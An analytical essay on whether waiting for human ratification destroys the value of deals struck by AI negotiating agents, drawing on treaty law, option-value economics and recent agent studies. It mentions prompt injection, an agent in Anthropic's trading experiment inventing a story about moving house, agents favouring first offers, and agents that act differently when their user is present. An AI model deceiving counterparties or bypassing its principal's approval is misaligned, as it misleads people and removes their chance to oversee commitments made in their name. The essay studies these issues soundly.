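# When waiting for human approval destroys the value of agreements negotiated by AI agents

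## What ratification is and why AI negotiation makes its delay matter

Ratification is the step in which the people a negotiator represents approve or reject the negotiated terms, which become binding if approved. Union members ratify a pay deal by voting on what their officials have negotiated, and states ratify treaties. For most of its history, the time ratification takes mattered less because bargaining itself took weeks or years. AI agents (programs built on language models that can carry out a task with little supervision) can finish bargaining in minutes, but the people who must approve the result are no faster than before.

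### From settled terms to a binding agreement

A homeowner who wants a new kitchen asks an AI agent to find a fitter. The homeowner is the principal, the person, firm or state on whose behalf an agent negotiates. At nine in the evening, the homeowner's agent and a local firm's agent agree on a price of $9,000, a list of materials and a start date, and record them in a final text. This is signing, which ends the negotiation but doesn't yet commit the homeowner to anything. At seven the next morning, the homeowner reads the text and approves it, which is ratification. The text says that the contract takes effect once the deposit arrives, so it enters into force when the deposit arrives on Friday. The ten hours between the agents settling the terms and the homeowner's decision are the approval lag, or T.

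Treaties go through the same steps more formally, under rules set out in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). An envoy negotiates under "full powers", a document in which a state names the person who may represent it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need one. The next step is signature. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that signing a treaty that requires ratification does not bind the state, but does oblige it in good faith not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the later act by which the state tells the other states that it consents to be bound. A vote in parliament is a separate step that may give a government the domestic authority it needs to ratify, according to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the text from which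 the convention developed. A treaty can enter into force much later still. The Vienna Convention opened for signature on 23 May 1969 but did not enter into force until 27 January 1980.

In the law of agency, ratification usually means adopting something that an agent did without authority. The treaty sense of ratification fits AI negotiation better. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal machinery to govern AI agents, points out that an AI agent is not an agent in law, so "agent" here has its everyday meaning of whoever, or whatever, does the negotiating.

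### What the approval is for

The most obvious reason to keep ratification is that agents make mistakes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with one another over supply contracts 9,840 times. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of the negotiations, but the weakest tier accepted a contract that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, against 0.6% for the middle tier and 0.0% for the strongest. Weak models therefore need a check and strong ones hardly do, at least for errors of this kind. The check doesn't need a human either, because finding a loss only takes arithmetic, and Liang and Xu recommend an automated profit check. A human reviewer is more useful when a contract is profitable but the principal doesn't want it.

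An agent can also end up serving someone else. Human envoys take bribes, and the Vienna Convention lets a state disown its consent to a treaty if another negotiating state corrupted its representative. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A built-in bias toward buyers or sellers may matter more. When Liang and Xu had models bargain against copies of themselves under a common prompt, the buyer took 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The strongest Qwen model, selling to strong models from the other two companies, kept only 27%. A firm that sold through it would lose a good deal of money even if no one had corrupted the agent. Ratification is probably a weak defence against this bias, because each contract looks acceptable on its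 own and the pattern shows only across many of them.

Even an agent that never erred or strayed would commit the principal to something the principal had not chosen. Ratification has given the principal that choice only fairly recently. According to the International Law Commission, it used to be a formality in which a sovereign confirmed that the envoy had been authorized to negotiate, and the sovereign had to ratify if the papers were in order. Over the nineteenth century it became a way for parliaments to control the treaties that governments made, so it came to depend on whether the state wanted the treaty.

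Some designs for AI agents return, in effect, to the older question of what the agent was authorized to do. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that an AI agent can create further agents so quickly, and in such numbers, that no principal could review them. It proposes writing down beforehand whether an agent may delegate and within what limits. This handles the volume, but a principal who signs such a document approves a range of possible deals without seeing the one the agents eventually strike.

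People do seem to want the final say. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with an AI that recommended moves, commented on the player's own moves, or played in the player's place. About 44% preferred the AI that recommended moves, which they could overrule, and 19% preferred the one that played for them. Yet only access to the AI that played for them significantly raised the groups' joint gains, because people who could overrule the AI often altered or ignored offers that would have created more value. This weakens the case for ratification, since it suggests that human review can reduce the value of a deal even when it takes no time. I would be cautious about applying the result to ratification, though, because the players were reviewing single moves rather than a finished agreement, and because a game that assigns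 every chip a dollar value leaves people with little private knowledge to contribute.

### A market without ratification

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) dropped ratification entirely. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 employees, gave each a budget of $100, and had Claude interview them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Claude agents then traded the employees' belongings with one another on Slack for a week. The agents never checked with their humans to confirm a deal or ask for guidance during a bidding war. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person. The employees also honored a deal for one of them to spend a day with another's dog.

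So people honoured deals they had never approved, though the conditions were very favourable. The traders were colleagues, Anthropic had told them at the outset that the exchanges would really take place, and the median price was $12. Anthropic adds in a footnote that it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

The experiment also gives some idea of what ratification would have caught. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which he would have spotted at a glance but no automated profit check would have flagged. Another agent, chatting about the dog, made up a story about having just moved house. But even afterwards, the employees did not see that the model they were given affected their prices. Anthropic ran three more copies of the market, and in two of them it gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place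 of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. On a seven-point scale, people rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 11 preferred the results that Haiku had got them.

Many of these people could not tell that they had done worse, even though they were looking at finished deals and had practically no deadline. Review accuracy, the share of bad deals that a human reviewer catches and refuses, can evidently be high when the deal is for a duplicate snowboard and low when the price is 15 or 20% off.

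### Minutes on one side, months on the other

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better comparison of bargaining speed. In the study, 216 people played a chip-trading game in groups of three, with two nine-turn games in a 30-minute session, so each game took at most 15 minutes. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, played from the same starting positions. At the middle of three difficulty levels, GPT-4o captured 62% of the possible gains and the people 59%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, with 42 to 45% across the three levels. Both models settled "near-instantaneously", though Qian and colleagues mention this only in passing and the models date from 2024. Stronger models may well take longer. In Liang and Xu's negotiations the strongest tier averaged 3.25 rounds and the weakest 2.75. But an extra half-round of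 machine-written offers adds far less delay than waiting for a person who is asleep.

The gap widens as agents negotiate more deals. Liang and Xu mention that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that a single competition ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. At one minute each, a person would need 3,000 hours to read that many outcomes. Even Project Deal would have needed 372 approvals, two for each deal. States faced a milder form of this problem in the twentieth century. The International Law Commission records that as their economic and technical dealings multiplied, they turned to less formal agreements, such as exchanges of notes, which usually bind on signature alone. Skipping ratification is probably right for AI agents' $12 purchases as well.

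It isn't adequate for larger agreements, which AI may also speed up. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that near-term systems could make complex negotiations among many parties much easier.

How long approval takes depends mostly on who gives it. A user at the screen can answer at once. In one transcript in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an agent is told to accept a loss of $43 out of $100 if the other side won't budge. It accepts the loss, then asks its user to approve those exact terms, and the user agrees in the next message. Consumers who are away from the screen answer when they next look at their phones, which might be in ten minutes or the following day. Company boards often meet every quarter, and although a chair can call a special meeting, the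 directors will still want papers and a few days. These times for consumers and boards are rough estimates. In Britain the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, which takes more than a month even if nobody objects. The Vienna Convention's ten years are an extreme case, because that treaty needed 35 states to join before it could enter into force. The ten years therefore reflect when the thirty-fifth state joined, not how long a typical parliament takes.

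Better summaries would shorten some of these waits but not remove them, if *Relic* (2026) is a guide. The project built a standing organisation of AI agents with a human in charge, and tested ways of showing that person what was going on. Clearer presentation helped people understand a situation faster, but they still did not decide as fast as the agents, and in some sessions useful work moved ahead while the human was still thinking.

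### When waiting costs something

Waiting for approval doesn't destroy an agreement if its terms stay available. If the kitchen firm holds its price for a week, the homeowner loses nothing by taking a night to decide. A parliament that spends a year on a trade treaty loses a year of trade under it, but can still approve the treaty at the end.

The models in Liang and Xu's study took 2.98 rounds on average to reach agreement, against a theoretical 1.25. They captured 95.4% of the available gains if a gain is worth the same whenever it arrives. When Liang and Xu recalculated the same negotiations on the assumption that each further round shrinks the gains, the delay destroyed between 21 and 34% of them. They treat this shrinkage as a stress test, not an estimate of the real loss from a round of delay. For AI agents that trade messages in seconds, that loss would normally be very small.

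Waiting for approval does damage when the offer, the price, the danger or the other side's conduct changes before the reviewer answers. Whether to wait anyway depends on how that damage compares with the harm from the bad deals the reviewer would catch.

An exploding offer expires unless the principal accepts it almost immediately, which is impossible if the principal is asleep. In fast markets, the offer may stand while the price moves, so a side that can still back out gains at the expense of one that can't. When rivals in a race agree to hold back from something each would like to do first, a delay gives either one time to defect, gaining for itself at the expense of the cooperative arrangement. In a crisis, the danger grows during the wait, and the other side may read silence as a refusal.

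The International Law Commission's draft rules on treaties forbade a state that had consented to a treaty from frustrating its object before entry into force. Because some treaties take a very long time to come into force and others never do, this duty held only so long as entry into force was "not unduly delayed", which meant it lapsed in the cases with the longest waits.

When waiting would be too damaging, the parties can start before the principal approves. Under provisional application, they carry out all or part of the agreement before ratification, and under United Nations guidance a state may normally stop at any time. An interim agreement is a separate, narrower deal, usually with a time limit, that applies while the full one is being negotiated or awaiting approval. Default expiry lets an arrangement run but ends it on a set date unless the principal actively approves it. All of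 these create an exit cost, which is what a principal loses by refusing an arrangement that has already begun. For example, a homeowner who first reads the contract after the fitter has removed the old sink can still refuse, but would be left without a sink.

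## How to calculate whether waiting is worth it

Some good deals lapse while an agent waits for approval, but acting without approval lets some bad deals through. A small model can express both losses in dollars and find the approval lag beyond which waiting loses more than acting without approval. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up.

Suppose the kitchen firm has a cancellation next week and offers the slot at a discount to whichever customer takes it first. The homeowner's agent settles the terms in minutes. The deal has probability q = 0.9 of being good, in which case the homeowner gains G = $100 compared with going elsewhere. Otherwise it is bad, perhaps because the new units would cover a pipe the agent didn't know about, and the homeowner loses L = $300. The agent would drop a deal it knew was bad, but only the homeowner can tell, by reading the contract.

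If the agent commits the homeowner immediately, the deal is worth qG − (1−q)L on average, which is 90 − 30, or $60. If the agent waits, and the homeowner approves every good deal and rejects every bad one, the average rises to qG, or $90, as long as the offer still stands when the homeowner answers.

### The chance that the offer survives

If an open offer is equally likely to lapse in every hour, its chance of surviving an approval lag of T is e^(−λT), where λ is the rate at which offers lapse and 1/λ is their average life. With an average life of 24 hours, 96% of offers survive one hour, 66% survive ten hours and 37% survive a day. Fewer than half last a day because a few offers last much longer and raise the average.

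The assumption that every hour of waiting is equally risky suits a slot that any customer might take. It doesn't suit an offer that stays open until noon on Friday, because the principal can safely wait until noon but would lose the deal by answering an hour late.

With a perfect review, waiting is worth e^(−λT)·qG. It beats binding at once as long as

T < (1/λ) · ln[ qG / (qG − (1−q)L) ]

which here is 24 × ln(90/60), or about 9.7 hours. A homeowner who takes ten hours to answer, from nine in the evening to seven in the morning, would do better to let the agent bind at once, though only by 67 cents. After a full day the gap is $27.

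The longest worthwhile wait depends heavily on how often the agent strikes a bad deal. If agents struck bad deals only as often as Liang and Xu's models accepted loss-making contracts, with everything else unchanged, waiting would be worthwhile for up to 30 hours with the weakest models and up to 26 minutes with the middle tier. With these stakes, binding at once loses money on average if more than a quarter of deals are bad. The best alternative to waiting is then to refuse the deal, which earns nothing, so waiting for a perfect review is worthwhile however long it takes. The gain may be small, though. If 30% of deals are bad, a three-day wait is worth about $3.50.

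The approval lag is rarely fixed, because one person may be answering several agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a person who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. In their model, each unfinished task accumulates a penalty over time, whereas here delay brings a chance of losing the deal. They show that no rule that scores each question separately can be the best, because the right order depends on everything else in the queue.

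Something similar happens with offers that lapse. Suppose ten deals like the homeowner's arrive together, and the principal can review one an hour. Waiting is worth $86 for the first deal but only $59 for the tenth, which is less than binding at once is worth, so the agent should bind on the tenth immediately.

Waiting is worth more, however, when the lag varies than when it is fixed at the same average, because quick answers save more value than slow ones lose. If a principal has a one-in-ten chance of checking in each hour, the average lag is ten hours and waiting is worth $63, compared with $59 if the lag is always ten hours.

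Wang and colleagues also find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, since the person can answer while the work continues. A negotiating agent could likewise ask its principal about a doubtful term while it haggles over the others, so that part of the wait passes before the terms are settled.

### Reviewers who miss things

So far we have assumed that the homeowner catches every bad deal. If the homeowner catches only a fraction a of them, waiting is worth e^(−λT)·[qG − (1−q)(1−a)L], which with these numbers is e^(−λT)·(60 + 30a).

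| Approval lag | Offers that survive | Reviewer catches every bad deal | Reviewer catches half | Reviewer catches none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $90 | $75 | $60 |
| 1 hour | 96% | $86 | $72 | $58 |
| 4 hours | 85% | $76 | $63 | $51 |
| 10 hours | 66% | $59 | $49 | $40 |
| 24 hours | 37% | $33 | $28 | $22 |

Binding immediately is worth $60, however long a review would take. Waiting for a review that catches nothing is therefore never worthwhile, because some offers lapse during the wait and the review does nothing to offset that loss. This also holds when deals lose money on average, because refusing them outright is better than waiting for a useless review. Waiting is worthwhile for up to 5.4 hours if the reviewer catches half the bad deals, and for up to 70 minutes if the reviewer catches a tenth of them.

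*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proves a more general version of this result. In the game, a robot can carry out a plan, drop it, or announce it and wait for a person to allow or block it. If the person allows the plan with probability p regardless of how good it is, waiting is worth p times the plan's expected value. Waiting is then never worth more than the better of the other two options, because going ahead is worth the full expected value and dropping the plan is worth zero.

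If the person always blocks harmful plans, allows the rest and causes no delay, waiting is never the worse choice. The gain from waiting is the amount good plans add to the average or the amount bad plans subtract from it, whichever is smaller. For the homeowner, these amounts are $90 and $30, so waiting adds $30.

Delay does no harm in the game, but a lapsed offer can be treated as a refusal unrelated to the deal's quality. If a third of offers lapse within ten hours, a perfect reviewer who takes ten hours gets the same result as an instant one who rejects a third of all deals at random before reading the rest.

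Reviewers also refuse deals they should accept. If the homeowner catches every bad deal but turns down one good deal in three, the review adds nothing even when it takes no time. Players who overruled the AI in Zhu and colleagues' chip-trading study showed that this is a real risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. Suppose such a reviewer lets through 5% of the $300 losses and refuses 27% of the $100 gains. The review then adds only about $4, and waiting is worthwhile for up to about an hour and forty minutes. Some people are too unreliable to have an off switch at all, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car.

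### Starting with a right to back out

The agent can also start the work at once and reserve a right to cancel, as in provisional application. The offer can't lapse, because the homeowner has taken it. The firm charges k for the right to cancel, since it may be left with an empty week. If the review catches a bad deal after work has begun, the homeowner loses the exit cost c instead of L. Let r be the review accuracy at that stage. Provisional action is then worth

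qG − (1−q)·[r·c + (1−r)·L] − k

If c is $40 and k is $5, this comes to 90 − 4 − 5, or $81, with perfect review, which is $21 better than binding at once. It also beats waiting once the approval lag passes about 2.5 hours. With a shorter lag, the homeowner should wait, because the few offers that lapse in that time cost less than the fee and the cancellations.

The value of provisional action also depends on review accuracy. With these numbers, it is worth 55 + 26r dollars. If r is below about 0.19, it is worth less than binding at once, because the homeowner is paying for a right that is rarely used. An r that low is plausible, since people may be less willing to refuse once work has begun. In general, the fee is worth paying only if r(1−q)(L−c) is more than k. If the agent strikes fewer than two bad deals in a hundred, the $5 fee isn't worth paying even if the reviewer catches all of them.

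In investment theory, the right to cancel is a put option, the right to sell something at a set price. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1995) models a firm that buys equipment without knowing how profitable it will be. Being able to resell the equipment later, even at a loss, gives the firm more reason to buy now. Being able to buy more later gives it less reason, but this effect weakens as the later price rises. For the homeowner, a lower exit cost works like a higher resale price, and an offer that may be gone by morning works like equipment that will cost more next year.

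The exit cost, c, is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes classes for how reversible an AI agent's actions are. It counts an action as fully reversible only if someone has saved the earlier state, the principal can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An agreement nearly always fails the last condition, because the other side is an outsider who acts on it. A principal who cancels can then offer compensation at most, so c is rarely zero.

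Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 software tools that agents use. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These ratings are still uncertain. When Sufi later reviewed 150 of the tools with an AI's help, only half of the new ratings matched the draft, and most of the changes were to a less reversible class.

They also had an agent edit text files that someone else then changed. Restoring the saved copy undid the agent's edit but also erased the other person's later work. Exit costs grow in the same way when other people build on an agreement. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, says that handing a decision to a person helps most before the agent has committed to anything, and may help less as side effects accumulate.

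The answer changes considerably if the exit cost c rises as work goes on. Suppose c starts at $40 and rises by $20 for every hour of work before the review. Even with perfect review, provisional action is then the best choice only if the approval lag is between about 7.3 and 10.5 hours. If the lag is shorter, the homeowner should wait. If it is longer, the agent should bind at once, because too much of the kitchen will be torn apart by the time the homeowner cancels.

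### The option value of waiting

In the 1970s, economists studying land development worked out why waiting has value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), asked how to evaluate an irreversible development whose benefits are uncertain. Fisher restates the problem in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) with a tract of land and two periods. The owner can develop the land now, or keep it and decide in the second period, once the uncertainty has cleared.

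An owner who replaces the unknown benefits with their averages chooses the option with the best average. An owner who keeps the land until the benefits are known can choose the best option in each case. The second owner never does worse on average, and the difference between their average results is the option value, which Fisher writes as E[max{·}] − max{E[·]}, where E is the average. For the homeowner, choosing after a perfect review is worth $90 and choosing on averages is worth $60, so the option value is $30, the same as in the off-switch game.

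Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a similar theory for business investment. Fisher shows that the two theories are formally equivalent, and that the ability to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, also concludes that delay has no benefit if further information can't resolve the uncertainty.

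*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 10% interest rate, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit is $386 in today's money. The chance to wait is therefore worth $86, so the firm should wait, even though the usual rule is to invest whenever the expected income exceeds the cost.

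If the firm could only build now or never, it should build now. Pindyck adds that irreversibility matters less when the firm can't wait long or when waiting is expensive, as when a rival might enter the market. By the same arithmetic as for the homeowner's offer, the expected profit from waiting would fall below $300 if a rival had more than about a 22% chance of taking the firm's place during the year.

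Waiting can be irreversible too, so this literature doesn't imply that people should always be slow to make irreversible choices. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where a government that postpones action keeps its money but allows warming that it can't reverse. Similarly, a homeowner who is asleep when an offer expires can't get it back.

In the factory and forest examples, nobody can get the information sooner. The widget price will change next year whatever the firm does. The homeowner, by contrast, can learn everything useful by reading for a few minutes in the morning, and nothing about the contract changes overnight. Most of the approval delay therefore provides no information, and a principal loses nothing by answering sooner.

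*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), by an author at a venture capital firm, models a company deciding whether to adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait for better technology. The pilot beats waiting only if what the company learns from it is worth more than the pilot costs. The model leaves out rivals, so a company that waits can still adopt later on the same terms, and learning is the pilot's only advantage. When offers lapse, starting early also secures the deal, so provisional action can be worthwhile even if it teaches the principal nothing.

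The evidence on the size of option values is limited and mixed. In a 2008 survey described in the OECD chapter, Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. Respondents valued waiting a year to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up. Bulte and colleagues found in 2002 that, for Costa Rican forests, the option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Both studies concern public goods, so they provide little evidence about contracts.

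### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out rivals who might use the wait to defect. With such a rival, the loss from waiting would depend on how fast each side can respond to the other. The model also treats deals one at a time, so it ignores what the principal could learn about later deals from a mistake in an earlier one.

AI agents tend to repeat their mistakes. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models five times each on 156 scenarios about whether to act or check with the user. Depending on the model, all five answers were the same in 53 to 94% of scenarios. These were everyday tasks such as deleting files and moving meetings, but an agent that misreads a contract clause will probably misread it in the next contract too.

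Suppose a firm's agent makes 1,000 deals like the homeowner's and commits to each one without waiting for approval. If the mistakes are independent, the firm will almost always gain between $52,000 and $68,000. If the same flaw affects either all the deals or none of them, the firm has a 90% chance of gaining $100,000 and a 10% chance of losing $300,000. The average gain is $60,000 either way, but a small firm might not survive a $300,000 loss.

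A shared flaw also makes review faster, because a reviewer can learn about all the contracts by reading one. The firm could hold the whole batch while someone reads a few contracts, and the approval lag would be the time needed to read those few. This works only if the reviewer can see the flaw. It would hardly have helped the people in Anthropic's trading experiment who never noticed the weaker model's worse prices.

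The model also gives no weight to consent for its own sake. Pochampally separates asking for a missing fact from asking for permission, which a user may want to give even when the agent already knows everything relevant. In one pair of scenarios, the agent is about to make the same calendar change, but in one version the user has asked for it and in the other the user has only asked the agent to look for conflicts. Across pairs of this kind, three computer-science students voted to let the agent act 81% of the time when the user had asked for the action and 53% when the user hadn't. They evidently cared about permission, though they often didn't require it.

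We can at least calculate how much having the final say must be worth to justify waiting. If the homeowner takes ten hours to answer, it must be worth more than 67 cents. If the answer takes 24 hours, it must be worth more than about $27, which is a lot for a deal that gains at most $100. Members of a parliament would probably value the final say much more relative to the stakes, since voters elected them to make such decisions.

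## Offers that expire before a person can answer

In the kitchen example, offers lapse at random because another customer may take the slot. But the party making an offer often chooses when it lapses, and can choose a time before the principal is able to answer. Suppose the firm's agent settles the terms at nine in the evening and adds that the price holds until midnight. The homeowner won't read the contract until seven the next morning, so for them this is an exploding offer, even though three hours is a very long time for the two agents.

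### Why anyone sets a deadline that short

A short deadline stops the other side from comparing offers. Given a few days, the homeowner might get quotes from four more firms and find a cheaper one. An agent could collect those quotes well before midnight, so only a deadline of minutes or seconds would stop it from shopping around, but three hours is still short enough to keep the homeowner out of the decision.

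A short deadline also makes people commit before they know their other options. Niederle and Roth (2009), in *Market Culture*, describe this problem in the American job market for gastroenterology fellows, doctors starting out in that specialty. Employers made offers with short deadlines almost two years before the job began. Many would have preferred to hire later but feared that competitors would sign the best candidates first.

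Some short deadlines reflect a real constraint. Accreditation rules generally stop American hospitals from offering more training posts than planned, so hospitals make their offers one at a time. While one candidate decides, the next may go elsewhere. In the 1940s, the market for hospital residents adopted rules that kept offers open for longer, but these led to so much congestion that the market eventually moved to a centralised match.

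Slow approval can give a seller an honest reason to set a short deadline. A fitter with one free week might offer it to ten possible customers in turn. If each took ten hours to answer, going through them all would take 100 hours. If the customers' agents could bind them without asking first, it would take minutes.

The two kinds of deadline differ in what the offeror would lose by keeping the offer open until the principal can answer. The fitter might lose a booking. A company selling software subscriptions, which can't run out, would lose only if the buyer found something better in the meantime.

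A buyer often can't tell a real deadline from a false one. Participants in a workshop recorded in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treated urgency as a shortage of time, measured by comparing the time available with the time a decision requires. For a principal, the time required is the approval lag, and a false deadline creates the same apparent shortage as a real one. False deadlines are common on shopping sites. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how manipulative web design affects AI agents, describes countdown timers on offers that often remain valid after the timer runs out.

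### Five firms and six applicants

Niederle and Roth ran a laboratory experiment on how exploding offers affect a whole market. Each market had five firms and six applicants and lasted nine periods. The firms had fixed qualities from one to five. The applicants' qualities ran from one to six, but nobody knew them at the start. In periods one, four and seven, each applicant received a signal, which was a random number from one to ten. After the third signal, the applicants' final qualities were set by ranking their totals. Firms saw everyone's signals, while applicants saw only their own.

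Each firm could hire one applicant, and both earned the product of their qualities. The best firm and the best applicant would earn 30 points ($3) each if they matched. Anyone without a match earned nothing, and with six applicants for five jobs, at least one applicant always went unmatched. Total earnings were highest if the best firm hired the best applicant, the second-best firm hired the second-best applicant, and so on. Firms could not be sure how the applicants ranked until period seven.

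Niederle and Roth compared three sets of rules:

- **Exploding offers with binding acceptances.** A firm could choose to make an exploding offer, which lapsed unless the applicant accepted it in the same period, or an open offer, which the applicant could hold until period nine. Acceptances were final.
- **Open offers only.** Acceptances were again final.
- **Exploding offers with a right to renege.** Firms could make either kind of offer, but an applicant could drop an accepted job for a better one by paying one point.

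Students at Harvard Business School played 20 markets in a row, in seven sessions under the first set of rules and six under each of the others. In the first five markets, the rules made no significant difference to when firms hired. With experience, players learned to wait under the open-offer and renege rules, but not when exploding offers were binding. These are the results for the last five markets of each session:

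| Rules | First lasting acceptance after one signal | After two signals | After all three | Share of maximum earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding offers, binding acceptances | 71% | 29% | 0% | 93% |
| Open offers only | 0% | 23% | 77% | 96% |
| Exploding offers, right to renege | 30% | 10% | 60% | 98% |

The efficiency figures in the last column look close together because even random matching would earn 75% of the maximum. Of the remaining gain, the markets with binding exploding offers captured 72%, the open-offer markets 84% and the renege markets 92%.

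Waiting was a possible equilibrium under all three sets of rules, meaning that if everyone else waited, nobody gained by moving early. With binding exploding offers, however, a few cautious applicants could break this equilibrium. An applicant who refused an early offer risked getting a low final rank or finding that the good firms had no vacancies left. Weaker firms could sign applicants who were unwilling to take that risk, and stronger firms then had to make early offers too or lose people they would have wanted later. Under the open-offer and renege rules, firms gained little from early offers, because applicants could hold or accept one and still move to something better.

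The efficiency result for the right to renege is weaker than it appears in the table. Niederle and Roth left one renege session out of the efficiency figures because an applicant never accepted any offer, effectively leaving five applicants for five jobs. The p-value for the difference between the renege markets and the markets with binding exploding offers is 0.01 without that session and 0.07 with it. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the rules had no effect. The advantage of open offers over binding exploding offers (p = 0.03) doesn't depend on that session. Neither does the finding that the right to renege makes firms hire later, since the timing results include every session.

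Some players gained from early deals and others lost. Under binding exploding offers, the best firm earned 16% less than in the open-offer markets, and the second-weakest firm earned 45% more. The two best applicants ended up at firms about 10% worse, and the fourth-best applicant at a firm 49% better. Niederle and Roth note that these differences can make it hard for participants to agree on reform. The differences also mean that the people who set very short deadlines are often those who would do worst if applicants could compare offers.

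### The April 15 rule

American graduate schools have a rule against exploding offers. The Council of Graduate Schools, an association of universities, has tried since the mid-1960s to discourage early deadlines, and over 350 universities subscribed to its resolution when Niederle and Roth wrote. Under the current text, its *April 15 Resolution* (2026), students need not answer an offer of financial support before 15 April, and if they accept one early, they can still withdraw.

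The council's board approved this version on 10 April 2026. It applies to offers for autumn 2027 onwards, according to *New April 15 Resolution for Fall 2027 Admissions* (Karnes, 2026). Under the previous version (Council of Graduate Schools, 2025), a student who changed their mind could resign in writing at any time up to 15 April. The new text asks students to give early notice as a courtesy but doesn't require them to decline formally before that date. This makes it easier for students to back out, but programmes may learn later than before that a place is free.

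The resolution covers funding but not admission, and its text sets no penalty for universities that break it. Some programmes within signatory universities, most commonly MBAs, don't follow it, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *April 15 Resolution FAQ*. Niederle and Roth think the rule works because graduate programmes admit many students at once and the exact number doesn't matter much. That reason wouldn't apply to a fitter with one free week, for whom it would matter a great deal whether a particular customer accepted.

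Gastroenterologists borrowed the idea when they set up a new match in 2006. Their professional organisations declared that applicants who had accepted an early offer could withdraw their acceptance and enter the match. In the first year, 121 of the 154 eligible programmes took part, and they filled 98% of the places they offered through it. The match and the right to withdraw were introduced together, so these figures can't show how much each contributed.

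Federal judges have had less success in reforming how they hire law clerks. Most appellate judges agreed to hire a year later than had become customary, and hiring did move later, but judges kept making exploding offers. Law students almost never go back on a promise to a federal judge, so a right to renege would help them little. In a survey taken after the change, respondents most often said that students had accepted an offer on the first day judges could make one.

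### Agents that take the first offer

An AI agent that can bind its principal may behave like the nervous applicants. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents ordered Mexican food or hired contractors from agents representing businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever, which gave a quick reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

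The order of businesses in the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents settle for the first acceptable proposal without really comparing. A seller dealing with such an agent doesn't need an exploding offer, because it can prevent comparison just by replying first.

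These selection rates don't show how much the customers lost, but another test by Bansal and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that accepting early proposals was part of the cause, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor proposal first.

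Later evidence is mixed. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels. Five, all small, took the first hotel listed 88 to 100% of the time. The other 23 considered the options, though two largely ignored price. But the models saw all the hotels at once, so the study tested the effect of list order and did not test whether a model that already has an acceptable offer will wait for a second.

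*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) comes closer to that situation. Its agent sells to three buyers whose opening bids were between $9.00 and $10.50. In the transcripts the paper compares, the untrained agent pursued the $10.50 bidder and ignored the other two, one of whom could have paid $40.11. After training, the agent offered all three its list price of $34.99 before settling on one. Training can apparently reduce the habit, and models newer than those in the Microsoft study may show less of it anyway.

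### Deadlines that the principal's own agent invents

A principal may also face a deadline that the other side did not set. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* introduces PRESENT, a framework for comparing negotiations with and without an involved user. The October 2026 study covers 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games with eight models. In the main comparison, one side had a user, played by another language model. This user could brief the agent, answer its questions, and approve or reject the final deal.

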